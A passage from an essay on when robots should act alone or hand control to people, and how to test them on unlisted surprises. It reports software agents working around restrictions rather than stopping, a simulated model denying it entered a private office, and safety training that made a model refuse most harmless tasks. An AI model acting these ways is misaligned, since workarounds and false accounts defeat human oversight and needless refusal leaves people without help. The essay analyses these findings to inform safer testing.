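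### Human control, narrow tasks or more autonomy

Murphy argues for human control of rescue robots first because responders want to see inside places they can't enter. A robot that searched alone and reported "nobody here" would not let them do that. In an interview for Demaitre's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* (2021), she said that people look for victims and structural damage at the same time, and that nobody knows how to model what they are looking for. She had seen something unexpected at every disaster.

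If a person has to watch the video anyway, handing them control takes little extra effort and almost no time. This makes human control much more attractive in rescue than in elder care, where a robot is often meant to free someone from watching. Murphy does want robots to do more for themselves, and she compared good shared control to riding a horse, where the rider gives a direction and trusts the horse to place its feet. So part of the dispute is about which decisions to automate. For example, a snake robot could work out how to get past a pipe while a person chooses which part of the building to search.

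Another way to reduce risk is to give robots less to decide. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines, and that a robot that gets 99 percent of its 10,000 daily movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day. A narrow task leaves fewer kinds of mistake to find and prevent. Some developers of software agents have also limited what their agents can decide. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that seven of 35 developers required people to confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions, and that one had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". These limits made the agents less flexible.

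People can also adapt the building to the robot. A family could take up loose rugs, keep the water bottle in one place and fit a rail beside the bed. Some of these changes would prevent falls even if the robot didn't work. But a home's layout changes, as the New Hampshire team found when housekeeping staff moved the furniture, and rescuers can't adapt a collapsed building this way before they search it.

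Honig and Oron-Gilad treat everyone connected with the robot as a source of resilience, including its user, bystanders, support staff and maker. When Maggie's robot breaks down in the shopping mall, a security guard could put her belongings in a trolley and store the robot until a technician arrives. Her daughter could instead collect Maggie and the robot. An experienced owner of the same model could help find the fault, and other robots of that model could share what they had learned from similar faults.

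These solutions need preparation so that the guard can move the robot, the daughter can lift it into a car, and a stranger can follow its instructions. In the formula, this preparation shortens t and raises h without making the robot smarter. The idea is appealing, but the paper supports it with a theory and an imagined case, not measurements.

Honig and Oron-Gilad also describe how the network could fail. If the robot started a fire, bystanders might refuse to go near it and worried owners might overwhelm the call centre. The robot might try to lead people to an exit but block it by walking too slowly.

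The case for autonomy is strongest when a robot can't count on getting help. Help may come too late, as it would for a Mars lander, or not at all, as for the Solem after its radio failed and its rope broke. It may also be scarce. If each home robot needed a remote operator for six minutes in every hour, one operator could serve at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because some calls would overlap. A power cut or faulty update could make hundreds of robots call at once.

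These arguments justify autonomy when help will probably take longer than t*, but they do not show that a robot needs to be resourceful in general. Designers could cover two of the worst cases by preparing in advance a way for the robot to back out of rubble without a radio and a way for it to lower a person safely. Even backing out of rubble may be difficult. Murphy said in 2021 that it was premature to expect a robot to return at the push of a button, and a year later the team in Essen still did not trust its robot to drive itself over loose ground.

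### What handing over costs

The time t includes any signal delay and the time a remote person needs to understand the scene. Murphy told Demaitre that driving a robot in a confined space is like looking through a straw without being able to turn around. The operator has to work out which way up the robot is, what it is touching and what has just happened.

A recording of the minute before the call would probably help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. In its tests, AI models had to choose a safe response from a sequence of images. With only the latest image, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of completely correct decisions fell from 57.4 to 43.1 percent. People may be better at reconstructing events from a single picture, but they would still lack the same information.

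Operators also have limited attention. Murphy divides the demands on them into doing the task, perceiving a distant place through a screen, and working with other people. During the response to Hurricane Harvey, for example, experts and decision-makers looked over operators' shoulders. A handover can increase all three demands, and an operator who supervises several robots may be thinking about another robot when one asks for help.

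Asking for help is less useful when the request is vague. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave two language models twelve healthcare tasks, such as registering patients and delivering supplies, then introduced three rounds of increasingly serious problems. After the last round, all 120 action plans relied on human support, but only 62 directed a concrete request to an identifiable person or team. The study suggests that a good handover should name the recipient, make a specific request, provide the evidence, state what the agent will keep doing, and confirm that the recipient has taken over. The models produced only written plans, which nobody tested on a robot.

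A robot that loses its network connection may lose its strongest AI model as well as its remote helpers, so it could be least able to handle something new when it can't ask for help. Google DeepMind offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself because, as Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, many robots have to work without an internet connection. But according to the model's documentation (Google DeepMind, 2026), it has limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training.

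When a robot in a home hands control to a remote helper, the helper can also see inside the home. Falls and near-falls often happen in bathrooms and bedrooms, where the New Hampshire families did not want cameras. Honig and Oron-Gilad ask who decides what a robot may share and with whom, but do not answer the question. As a compromise, the camera could stay off until the person calls for help or a sensor detects a fall. But a confused person may not be able to call, and the helper would have no recording of what led to the fall.

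*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging a robot's requests for help by whether they resolve the uncertainty, the response time and the burden on people. Looking for more information can also be risky, since a robot that tugs a lamp to check whether its cord is caught may pull a pitcher off the table.

### Resourcefulness and rules

The ability to find an unplanned route to a goal can also help a machine get round a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which software agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The cases had little effect on the outside world. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,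 Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training.

A robot can improvise without disobeying if it can distinguish beliefs about how the world works from limits that people have set. It may test a belief such as "screws need screwdrivers", which the robot in Sarathy and Scheutz's example had to relax to use a coin instead. But it should keep to a limit such as "never lift her without a carer present" unless an authorised person changes it, since whoever set the limit may have had reasons that are missing from the robot's software.

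The two are sometimes hard to tell apart, since an instruction to use a special cup can sound like a habit. Bai and colleagues give a contrasting example, in which an agent whose job was to register patients told one with a bleeding hand to press on the bandage and keep the hand raised. The advice went beyond the agent's role, but most people would probably welcome it.

A robot's limits can also be wrong for the situation. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that a robot in a fire may need permission to walk faster than its normal top speed. Perseverance's planners had time to consider the risk before they relaxed a navigation rule. For emergencies that leave less time, designers can write the exception in advance, so the robot is still following a rule when it speeds up.

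Failing the task is a good default when V and r are both small, as they usually are for software. A program that stops halfway through filling in a form rarely hurts anyone. But if a robot is holding a person, failing the task has to include returning the person to a supported position, because stopping partway could injure them.

### Do models recognise physical danger?

A rule or a comparison of losses helps only if the robot notices the danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well AI models that could direct robots notice danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based partly on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

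When they read such scenarios as text, three leading models of the time identified the most likely type of injury in 92.3 percent of cases on average. They were worse at recognising risks in video, with a gap of 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. Another test gave models the limits of a particular robot, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and required them to point to things in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Training on this kind of reasoning reduced the violations. All of these models are now well out of date.

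DeepMind has since added two benchmarks. One of them, ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in July 2026, covers decisions much closer to the ones in this section. Parada writes that it measures whether a supervising model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model released with the benchmark could halt a humanoid when a person was nearby and resume work once the area was clear.

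The newest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released on November 10. It tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. This impressive result concerns deliberate misuse, so it is little evidence of what the robot would do when a sling slips.

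These tests do not cover timing well. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic does not include faults that occur at a particular moment or disturbances that develop while the robot works. Hansen and Xu report that their model's estimates of when a key event occurred in a video were off by 0.96 seconds on average, an error that could be too large when someone is losing their balance. *ARC* (2026) also points out that a good score does not establish what a particular robot may do in a particular building.

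Cui and colleagues tested more directly how models choose between recovering and handing over. Their benchmark contains 1,632 decisions based on AI-generated scenes. In each, a model can carry on, refuse, ask a question, continue with precautions, recover by itself or call a person. Recovery counts as correct only if the failure has done no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy.

| Model | Called a person when it could have recovered | Tried to recover when it needed a person |
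|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 55.6% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, but got only 61.5 percent of the decisions in image sequences completely right. Safety training eliminated one type of error in the small Qwen model but greatly increased the other. It also made the model restrict 71.9 percent of the harmless tasks in those sequences. An unnecessary call for help would delay the parked rover by a day, but could harm the woman in the sling as much as an unwise attempt to recover.

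### From software to robots

Some of the same models now control both software agents and robots, so evidence about software agents is relevant to robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulation, where Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so a robot in a real home should not be expected to fail at these rates.

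This suggests that text tests can show what a model will do once it correctly identifies a situation, but not whether it will do so from a robot's camera images. For example, a model that refuses to hand a child a knife in a text test may still hand one over through a robot if it misidentifies the knife or the child.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI systems controlling real robot arms received five kinds of deliberately hazardous instruction. In 300 trials they explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The arms did not necessarily complete the task in the other trials, but a robot still should not depend on its model to refuse. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect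 barrier alone. A force limit in the motor controller, for example, still works when the model's interpretation of the scene is wrong.

Evidence from software agents can also exaggerate some of the dangers robots pose. An agent on the internet can try many ways around an obstacle within seconds. A robot has to reach, grip and move to do this, which is often beyond its skill, and its movements give people more chances to notice what it is doing. However, a robot's physical mistakes, such as a fall, are usually harder to undo than a mistaken web request.

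Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that in 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A person who takes over a robot needs to know what it has just done, so the robot should send its sensor recordings along with the model's account.

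## How can a robot be tested on situations nobody has listed?

Benchmarks such as ASIMOV-Agentic can measure whether a model stops or asks for help in situations that somebody has written down, but developers can prepare for a situation once it appears in a public test. Ma and Zhang report in *Beijing to host robotics competition in October* (2026) that before a robot contest in Beijing in October 2026, the organisers announced 14 obstacle challenges simulating earthquakes, floods, fires and other hazards. They also opened an online platform with 14 simulated environments where teams could practise individual challenges. Such practice probably leads to better robots, but if a robot has crossed a broken bridge hundreds of times in simulation, crossing one at the contest doesn't test how it handles an unanticipated situation.

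The tester can know exactly what situation the robot will face, as long as the robot's designers don't. Sarathy and Scheutz's MacGyver Test depends on the same condition. If the designers had already programmed the robot to use a coin on the screw, the test's screw problem would require only ordinary planning. The hard part is keeping the situations secret from designers while still getting results that people can compare between robots.

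### Repeatable courses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed test methods for response robots, which the standards body ASTM International publishes. Most measure a single ability, using simple apparatus that any laboratory can build from the same drawings. Examples are ramps, hurdles, stairs and the "stepfield", a bed of square wooden posts cut to different heights. Some methods measure radio range or the smallest symbol the operator can read through the robot's camera. The operator sits out of sight and earshot of the apparatus, so the result depends on the operator and the interface as well as the robot.

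The robot repeats the task many times. A common target is 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, which a robot can meet by completing ten repetitions without a failure. If its true success rate were only 80 percent, its chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, which is below the 20 percent that 80 percent confidence allows.

A fire department can use such results to compare two robots from different countries, or to check whether a software update has made its own robot worse. Because the posts are the same every time, engineers can reproduce a fall to look for its cause. But the reliability figure applies only to the posts. A standard stepfield has none of the paper or heat that robots encountered at the World Trade Center. If these were added, developers could practise for them too, and the test still wouldn't show how a robot handles a hazard nobody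 has listed.

Standards can also be slow to change. China's general specification for firefighting robots dates from 2010, and its replacement, *Fire robot, Part 1* (National Fire and Rescue Administration, 2026), was still a draft awaiting approval in June.

### What contests catch

Contests test many abilities together under time pressure. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in California in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks inspired by the Fukushima accident, such as driving a vehicle, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, included a surprise task, which was to pull a lever on the first day and to move a plug to another socket on the second. Both surprises were fairly mild, since a robot that could turn a valve and use a power tool already had most of the necessary skills.

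The robots had no safety ropes, and many fell. Only Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP got up by itself. A team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, whose own robot did not fall or need rescuing, concluded that the human operators caused many of the failures and much of the good performance. The team recommended work on the interface between operator and robot as the cheapest way to improve performance.

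The rules affected what the contest measured. A team that physically rescued its robot lost ten minutes, which favored slow, careful driving. DARPA interrupted the main radio link for up to 30 seconds at a time to encourage autonomy, but a team could simply wait for the link to return. The rules didn't require walking, and the winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels. That was good engineering, but it makes the ranking weak evidence of how well two-legged robots cope with losing their balance.

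DARPA hid more from teams in its Subterranean Challenge. At the final in Kentucky in September 2021, each team had an hour to find objects such as backpacks, phones and dummy survivors in tunnels, rooms and caves it had never seen. One person supervised each team's robots, and a find counted only if the reported position was within five metres. The two best teams each scored 23 out of a possible 40, and a tie-break decided the winner. Radio reached so little of the course that robots had to do much of the exploring alone. But the teams knew in advance which kinds of object to look for, and the hidden layout mostly gave familiar variables new values, unlike the lamp cord around the pitcher handle.

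China's first national rescue-robot contest had surprises that apparently nobody had planned. Twenty-nine teams competed in the final in Guangzhou on October 23, 2026. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) describes smoke-filled rooms and a container heated to around 140 degrees Celsius. Outdoors, robot dogs had to carry supplies around a 150-metre loop with eight kinds of ground, including mud, logs up to 20 centimetres thick and uneven steps.

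According to *机器狗泥地趴窝 无人机频段互扰！* (Cover News, 2026), eight robot dogs started the semi-final carrying 30 kilograms each, and most got stuck at the logs. Four teams were knocked out after losing points for having people lift their robots. Several competitors said they had never tried such obstacles with that load in the laboratory, and that the weight made it hard for a fallen robot to get up. The logs and the load were part of the course, so these failures show poor preparation more than an inability to handle surprises.

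The mud was different because every run churned it up and made it deeper. Three of the four finalists fell there, and four people had to carry one 68-kilogram robot off the course. Drones taking off for other events disrupted the video links of several robot dogs. Some stood still for a long time, while others took a wrong turn and fell. The civilian video links all used the same two frequency bands, and one team had considered switching between them but found this worked poorly at the site.

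The only finalist that needed no human rescue had wheels on its legs. It paused at the mud, locked its wheels and trotted through in a mode its makers had built for sand. Its product manager told Cover News that they had not expected the mode to work so well in mud. Operators controlled all the robots remotely, so a person probably decided to switch modes. Even so, the robot used an existing skill in a new way that no official had written into the course.

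Accidents like these also make a contest unfair. A team that ran later met deeper mud, and a team that ran while drones were flying had a worse radio link. *The Radio Degradation Challenge* (Patchou, Böcker and Wietfeld, 2024) proposed a contest specifically about poor radio, to encourage teams to design the robot and its communications together. Organisers could then give every team the same interference, which would be fairer, but teams would know to expect it.

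Testers can partly solve this problem by placing objects at random. At a humanoid firefighting contest in Beijing in August, robots had 30 minutes to identify two randomly placed hazardous substances, close three randomly selected valves and put out a fire. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, reports that only three of the 12 teams that competed that day finished. Rain and changing light made the task harder. One team that finished had programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times and to stop once it saw white smoke. The robot needed two attempts to align its hand, and the planned retries worked in weather the team had not simulated.

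A contest gives each robot only a few runs, so it is much better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how often they happen. The results can also combine the robot's ability with the operator's. The October contest in Beijing had separate categories for remote and autonomous control, so people could at least tell which kind of control they were comparing.

### Hiding the novelty

In 2019 DARPA started a research programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams built AI agents, while others invented changes to the agents' worlds and kept those changes secret. Most of the worlds were games or simulations, such as Monopoly, a version of Angry Birds and a cart balancing a pole.

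The programme sorted novelty into eight types. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each type could mean for a robot.

| Type of novelty | Example for a robot |
|---|---|
| Object | A walking frame of a kind it has never seen |
| Agent | A visitor's dog that follows the robot |
| Action | Someone starts moving the robot by its arm |
| Relation | A lamp cord has caught around a pitcher handle |
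| Interaction | Two rescue robots drag each other's tethers |
| Environment | Dust makes every floor in the building slippery |
| Goal | Rescuers now want a gas reading before a search |
| Event | A ceiling falls halfway through the search |

Developers can use a list of types to learn what kinds of surprise to expect without learning the specific ones in a test. It also helps evaluators see which types they have neglected. For example, most of the "out of distribution" tests of VLAs described earlier changed objects or their surroundings, and few changed how one object was connected to another.

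In a typical SAIL-ON trial, the agent first played several ordinary rounds. Then, without warning, the world changed and stayed changed for the remaining rounds. Evaluators scored noticing and adapting separately. For noticing, they counted the trials in which the agent reported a change after it happened and raised no false alarm before it. For adapting, they divided the agent's performance after the change by a baseline agent's performance before it. In some trials, they told the agent when the change had occurred.

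Telling an agent that the game has changed helps show whether it struggles to notice the change or to adapt to it. Suppose the baseline agent averages 80 points in the familiar game. After the change, one agent scores 40 without being told and 72 when told, so its ratio to the baseline rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It can adapt but fails to notice the change. If another agent scores 40 without being told and 42 when told, better detection would hardly help it. The two agents would look equally bad if they were tested only without being told.

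The method has a practical limit, since a surprise is no longer secret once it has been used. If evaluators draw 5 surprises at random from a pool of 50 for each contest, the chance that a particular surprise has appeared after ten contests is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Most of the pool would then be public. Somebody has to keep inventing new surprises, and the test can cover only the situations they imagine.

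SAIL-ON's agents could also learn over many rounds. A care robot would have only one chance to notice the cord before the pitcher fell, so an agent that adapts well over 20 games of Monopoly is limited evidence of how the robot would perform.

### Starting from a failure

Another approach focuses less on creating surprises and more on testing whether a robot can recover from them. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with the LIBERO tabletop tasks, on which the best robot models now succeed almost every time. They let several models attempt the tasks without interfering and saved the state of the simulation after each mistake. This produced 2,178 failure scenarios from 130 tasks. In each scenario, the model being tested has to finish the original task from the failed state.

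The scenarios have four levels of difficulty. At the first level, the robot only has to repeat the action, for example after missing a mug that has not moved. At the second, it has to change the action because the mug has shifted but is still usable. At the third, it has to restore the object first, for example by setting a fallen container upright. At the fourth, something outside the original task has become an obstacle, such as a bowl blocking the way to a wine bottle.

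The paper gives full scores on both tests for two models. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on average in 97.1 percent of the original tasks and 23.0 percent of those started from failed states, while GR00T N1.5 fell from 86.5 to 17.8 percent. The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's average recovery rate as 20.8 percent, but the four results in its table average 23.0.

The table below shows the results by level. Each figure is a plain average over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

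| Model | Repeat the action | Change the action | Restore the object | Clear an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π0 | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π0-FAST | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0% |

Results decline clearly from left to right, and no model successfully cleared any obstacle in the largest group of tasks. Small differences between models are less reliable. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical results in seven of the 16 combinations of group and level, including all four in the largest group. This would be a remarkable coincidence for two different models and may be a copying error.

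The 23 percent recovery rate covers only failures, which Liu and colleagues define as states from which carrying on with the current plan is not enough. The benchmark excludes slips that a model corrects along the way, so the robot may recover from more than 23 percent of all its mistakes. The test is also harder than the original mistake in one respect, because the gripper starts fully closed in half of the attempts.

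The benchmark defines recovery consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's recovery rate across tasks, so a model that never recovers gets a perfect score, as the researchers acknowledge. The two models built on video prediction, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, scored highest on this measure but had the lowest recovery rates at the first two levels. The researchers' suggestion that these models recover more steadily therefore needs better evidence.

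Their evidence that recovery skills learned in training do not carry over to mistakes in normal operation is also weaker than it looks. Adding human demonstrations of recovery to the training data raised GR00T's recovery rate by 3.4 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 2.4, while success on the original tasks hardly changed. But GR00T fails only 13.5 percent of the original tasks, so rescuing another 3.4 percent of those failures would raise its success rate by about 0.5 percentage points. It actually rose by 0.7. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is less than 0.1 points, which is far too small to detect.

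The larger gap in the benchmark is that the robot starts after the failure, so it never has to detect when something goes wrong. Such detection was half of what SAIL-ON measured.

### Counting the cost of recovery

Two robots can both complete a task even if one recovers smoothly from problems and the other flounders for ten minutes. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) tries to measure the difference. The researchers ran ten systems, most of them planners based on language models, on 400 simulated household tasks, changing objects and instructions along the way, and recorded three things besides success.

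Recovery cost is the extra effort between the moment a robot leaves its normal course and the moment it gets back. In slightly simplified form,

C = (1/W) Σ (τₜ / τ*ₜ) gₜ

W is the amount of normal work that remained when the trouble started. For each step t of the recovery, τₜ is the time it took and τ*ₜ the normal time. The factor gₜ measures how abnormal the step was. It combines the excess thinking a, the excess movement b and the excess risk or lost progress c:

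g = √[(a² + b² + c²) / 3]

An excess of 1 means twice the normal amount. The full version also adjusts for how much these measures usually vary and how they vary together.

Suppose two robots are fetching a mug that someone has moved, with ten normal steps of work left. Both eventually deliver it.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until back on course | 4 | 8 |
| Time per step, compared with normal | 2 times | 4 times |
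| Excess thinking, movement and risk | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 1 |
| g | 1 | 3 |
| Recovery cost | 4 × 2 × 1 / 10 = 0.8 | 8 × 4 × 3 / 10 = 9.6 |

Robot B's recovery penalty is 12 times as large, although it needed only twice as many steps. This is partly because slow thinking probably counts twice, in both the time per step and g. A carer waiting for the mug would mainly notice that B took four times as long to get back on course.

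Stability measures how much a small disturbance, such as rewording an instruction, changes the way the robot carries out its task. The researchers use a score ℓ for how erratic an attempt is, and define

β = the largest value of |ℓ(disturbed) − ℓ(undisturbed)| / size of the disturbance

A low β is better. A robot that starts wandering between rooms because someone said "cup" instead of "mug" would have a high one.

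Stress capacity is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance is still acceptable. It is a rough attempt to measure Woods's graceful extensibility. At each level, the researchers compare progress, completion, recovery cost, instability and safety violations with thresholds, expressing each comparison as a ratio that falls below 1 if the system misses the threshold. Performance is acceptable if the K lowest ratios average at least 1.

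| System | Success | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL have almost equal success rates, but Reflexion's recoveries took 4.8 times as much effort, although CoPAL needed slightly more simulation steps overall. ReAct's recoveries took the least effort of all ten systems, but its success rate was poor. The measure adds up effort until the robot gets back on course, so it leaves out failed recoveries. A system that recovers only from easy disturbances can therefore look efficient.

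The paper's abstract reports that disturbances raised recovery cost by 25.2 among successful attempts, but the main text gives a rise in the average from 11.6 to 36.3, which is 24.7. Rounding could explain a difference of about 0.1, but not 0.5. The cost roughly tripled by either figure, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

The thresholds are a more serious weakness. CycleVLA has a higher stress capacity than Reflexion even though it completes fewer than a quarter of its tasks, which hardly fits the ordinary meaning of acceptable performance. Averaging can also hide danger. If K were 2, a robot with a safety ratio of 0.8 and a next-lowest ratio of 1.3 would average 1.05 and pass, despite having 25 percent more safety violations than the limit allows. The researchers also define a stricter monitor that uses only the lowest ratio. That monitor is the better choice for the safety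 term when a robot works near people.

A language model also rates each attempt's progress, and its ratings feed into the stability score. The vision-language judges in FailBench tended to rate ambiguous attempts as successes. Judging is easier here because the model also receives information from the simulator, which would not be available in a real home. The simulation also leaves out some consequences of failed recovery attempts. A simulated robot can bump into a simulated person many times without injuring anyone or being banned from the house.

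Developers can improve one measure at the expense of others. When the researchers modified one system to reduce its recovery cost, that cost fell by 43 percent, but the completion score also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. Changes meant to help under stress raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled the recovery cost. A buyer who saw only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong system.

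### A test for each job

No single test covers everything, but engineers can combine several methods on one test course. They could first run a robot on standard apparatus to measure its normal performance. An independent group could then add surprises and score separately whether the robot notices each one, how well it recovers and how much each surprise sets it back. The surprises should be based on the ways robots have failed in each job.

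| | Search and rescue | Space exploration | Elder care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary | Ground that worsens with use, radio quality, darkness, the operator's fatigue | Soil, slope, faults, signal delay, staff available | Furniture, light, the person's condition, which carer is present |
| Withhold | The layout and when the link will fail | The soil and the fault, from designers and controllers alike | Which objects are linked, and which instruction has a medical reason |
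| Record | Missed victims, minutes of human help, whether the robot got out | Whether it reached a safe state, what data it saved, days until work resumed | False reports of success, near misses, the carer's time, what the person wanted |

A rescue test should include the crew. Many failures in earlier deployments involved a tired pilot, an old setting or an overlooked picture, and most of them would not occur in a test where the robot's rested inventor drove it. Testers could give the robot to firefighters at the end of a night shift and hide objects for them to recognise on screen. They could also cut the radio link without warning when the robot is deep inside, as happened to the Solem. Recording who lifted, pulled or repaired the robot matters as much as recording the score. In Guangzhou, penalties for people rescuing robots made this help visible.

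Tests of a planetary robot should also test the engineers on Earth. Someone outside the project could put a hidden fault into a replica and have the team diagnose it through a 25-minute round-trip delay and a slow data link. The same outsider should choose the soil, since InSight's own team chose the sands for testing its mole, and those tests did not prepare it for Mars. A lander that cannot wait for instructions from Earth needs a different test, in which the fault appears during descent and the lander must handle it without help.

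Home tests raise an ethical problem because nobody should expose a person with dementia to a dangerous surprise. Actors and dummies fitted with sensors can take the older person's place in the first, riskier tests. An actor might pocket a pill and claim to have taken it, lean on the robot's arm, or say she feels "funny" without explaining. Later trials with older people could use harmless surprises, such as a moved chair or a missing bottle.

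Problems in a home can also accumulate. In each round of their written healthcare tasks, Bai and colleagues combined a technical fault, a change in the person's needs and a staffing problem, and carried anything unresolved into the next round. After the second round, 54 of 120 plans depended on a person to complete the core of the task, and after the third, 88 did. A test that introduced one problem at a time and reset the room after each would not reveal this shift of work back to people.

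Testers can also use a computer to generate situations that nobody has listed individually. A room of 100 objects contains 4,950 pairs. With five possible relations, such as tied together, stacked, leaning, stuck or hidden underneath, the computer would have 24,750 combinations to choose from. Most would be dull and some impossible, so a person would have to sort through a sample. One combination would be a lamp tied to a pitcher, which nobody would have had to think of beforehand. The developers could know how the combinations are generated without knowing which ones will be in the test. They could train the robot to handle relations in general, which is what a home robot needs.

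Some of the novelties in a test should be harmless. If every unfamiliar object signals danger, a robot can get a perfect safety score by stopping whenever it sees something new. Safety training pushed the small Qwen model in EmbodiSafety toward this behavior. The test should also record a failure when a care robot refuses to pass a sling because it looks unusual.

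## How much evidence should deployment require?

Rachman and colleagues point out that the 100 mistakes their 99-percent-reliable robot makes each day could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a robot therefore also needs to know how many of its mistakes would seriously hurt someone.

Suppose a robot makes N movements a day, a share p of them go wrong, and a share s of those mistakes cause a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries per day is

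N × p × s

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.01, a robot would make about 100 mistakes a day. If one mistake in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the robot would seriously injure someone about every 100 days. If one in a million did, the interval would be about 27 years, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would still seriously injure someone about every ten days.

Making mistakes less harmful helps as much as making them rarer. In the essay's imagined care home of 2036, a humanoid hands residents coffee in breakable cups. Serving cooler coffee in a plastic cup with a lid would lower s by making spills less harmful, even if the robot were no more accurate.

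A robot that averages 99 percent success can also be dangerously unreliable at one kind of movement. If 100 of the 10,000 movements were handovers to residents, the robot could fail half of them and still succeed 99.5 percent of the time overall.

### Breakdowns during a shift

If a robot fails at a constant rate, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/m)

The rescue and military robots that Carlson studied had a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 6 to 20 hours, which gives a 33 to 74 percent chance of a failure in eight hours of operation. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take an MTBF of about 800 hours.

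A constant rate means a robot is no more likely to fail in its eighth hour than in its first. Wear, dust and draining batteries often make later failures more likely. The formula counts only operating time. The World Trade Center crew searched for 13 minutes in a 12-hour shift, so each of its robots would have had at most a 3.5 percent chance of failing, even with an MTBF of six hours.

Both of that crew's robots broke down in the same gap. If the failures had been independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 800. The case is memorable partly because it was unusual, but the rubble probably made both robots far more likely to fail than the average failure rate suggests.

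### How much a clean record proves

A robot that has never failed may simply not have run for long enough. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The same reasoning works for time, so T hours without an injury give an upper bound of 3/T injuries per hour.

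Suppose a care home has five robots that each work ten hours a day. The table shows how long they would have to run without seriously injuring anyone to support different limits on the injury rate.

| Highest acceptable rate of serious injury | Robot-hours needed | One home | 100 such homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 60 days | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1.6 years | 6 days |
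| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 16 years | 60 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 164 years | 1.6 years |

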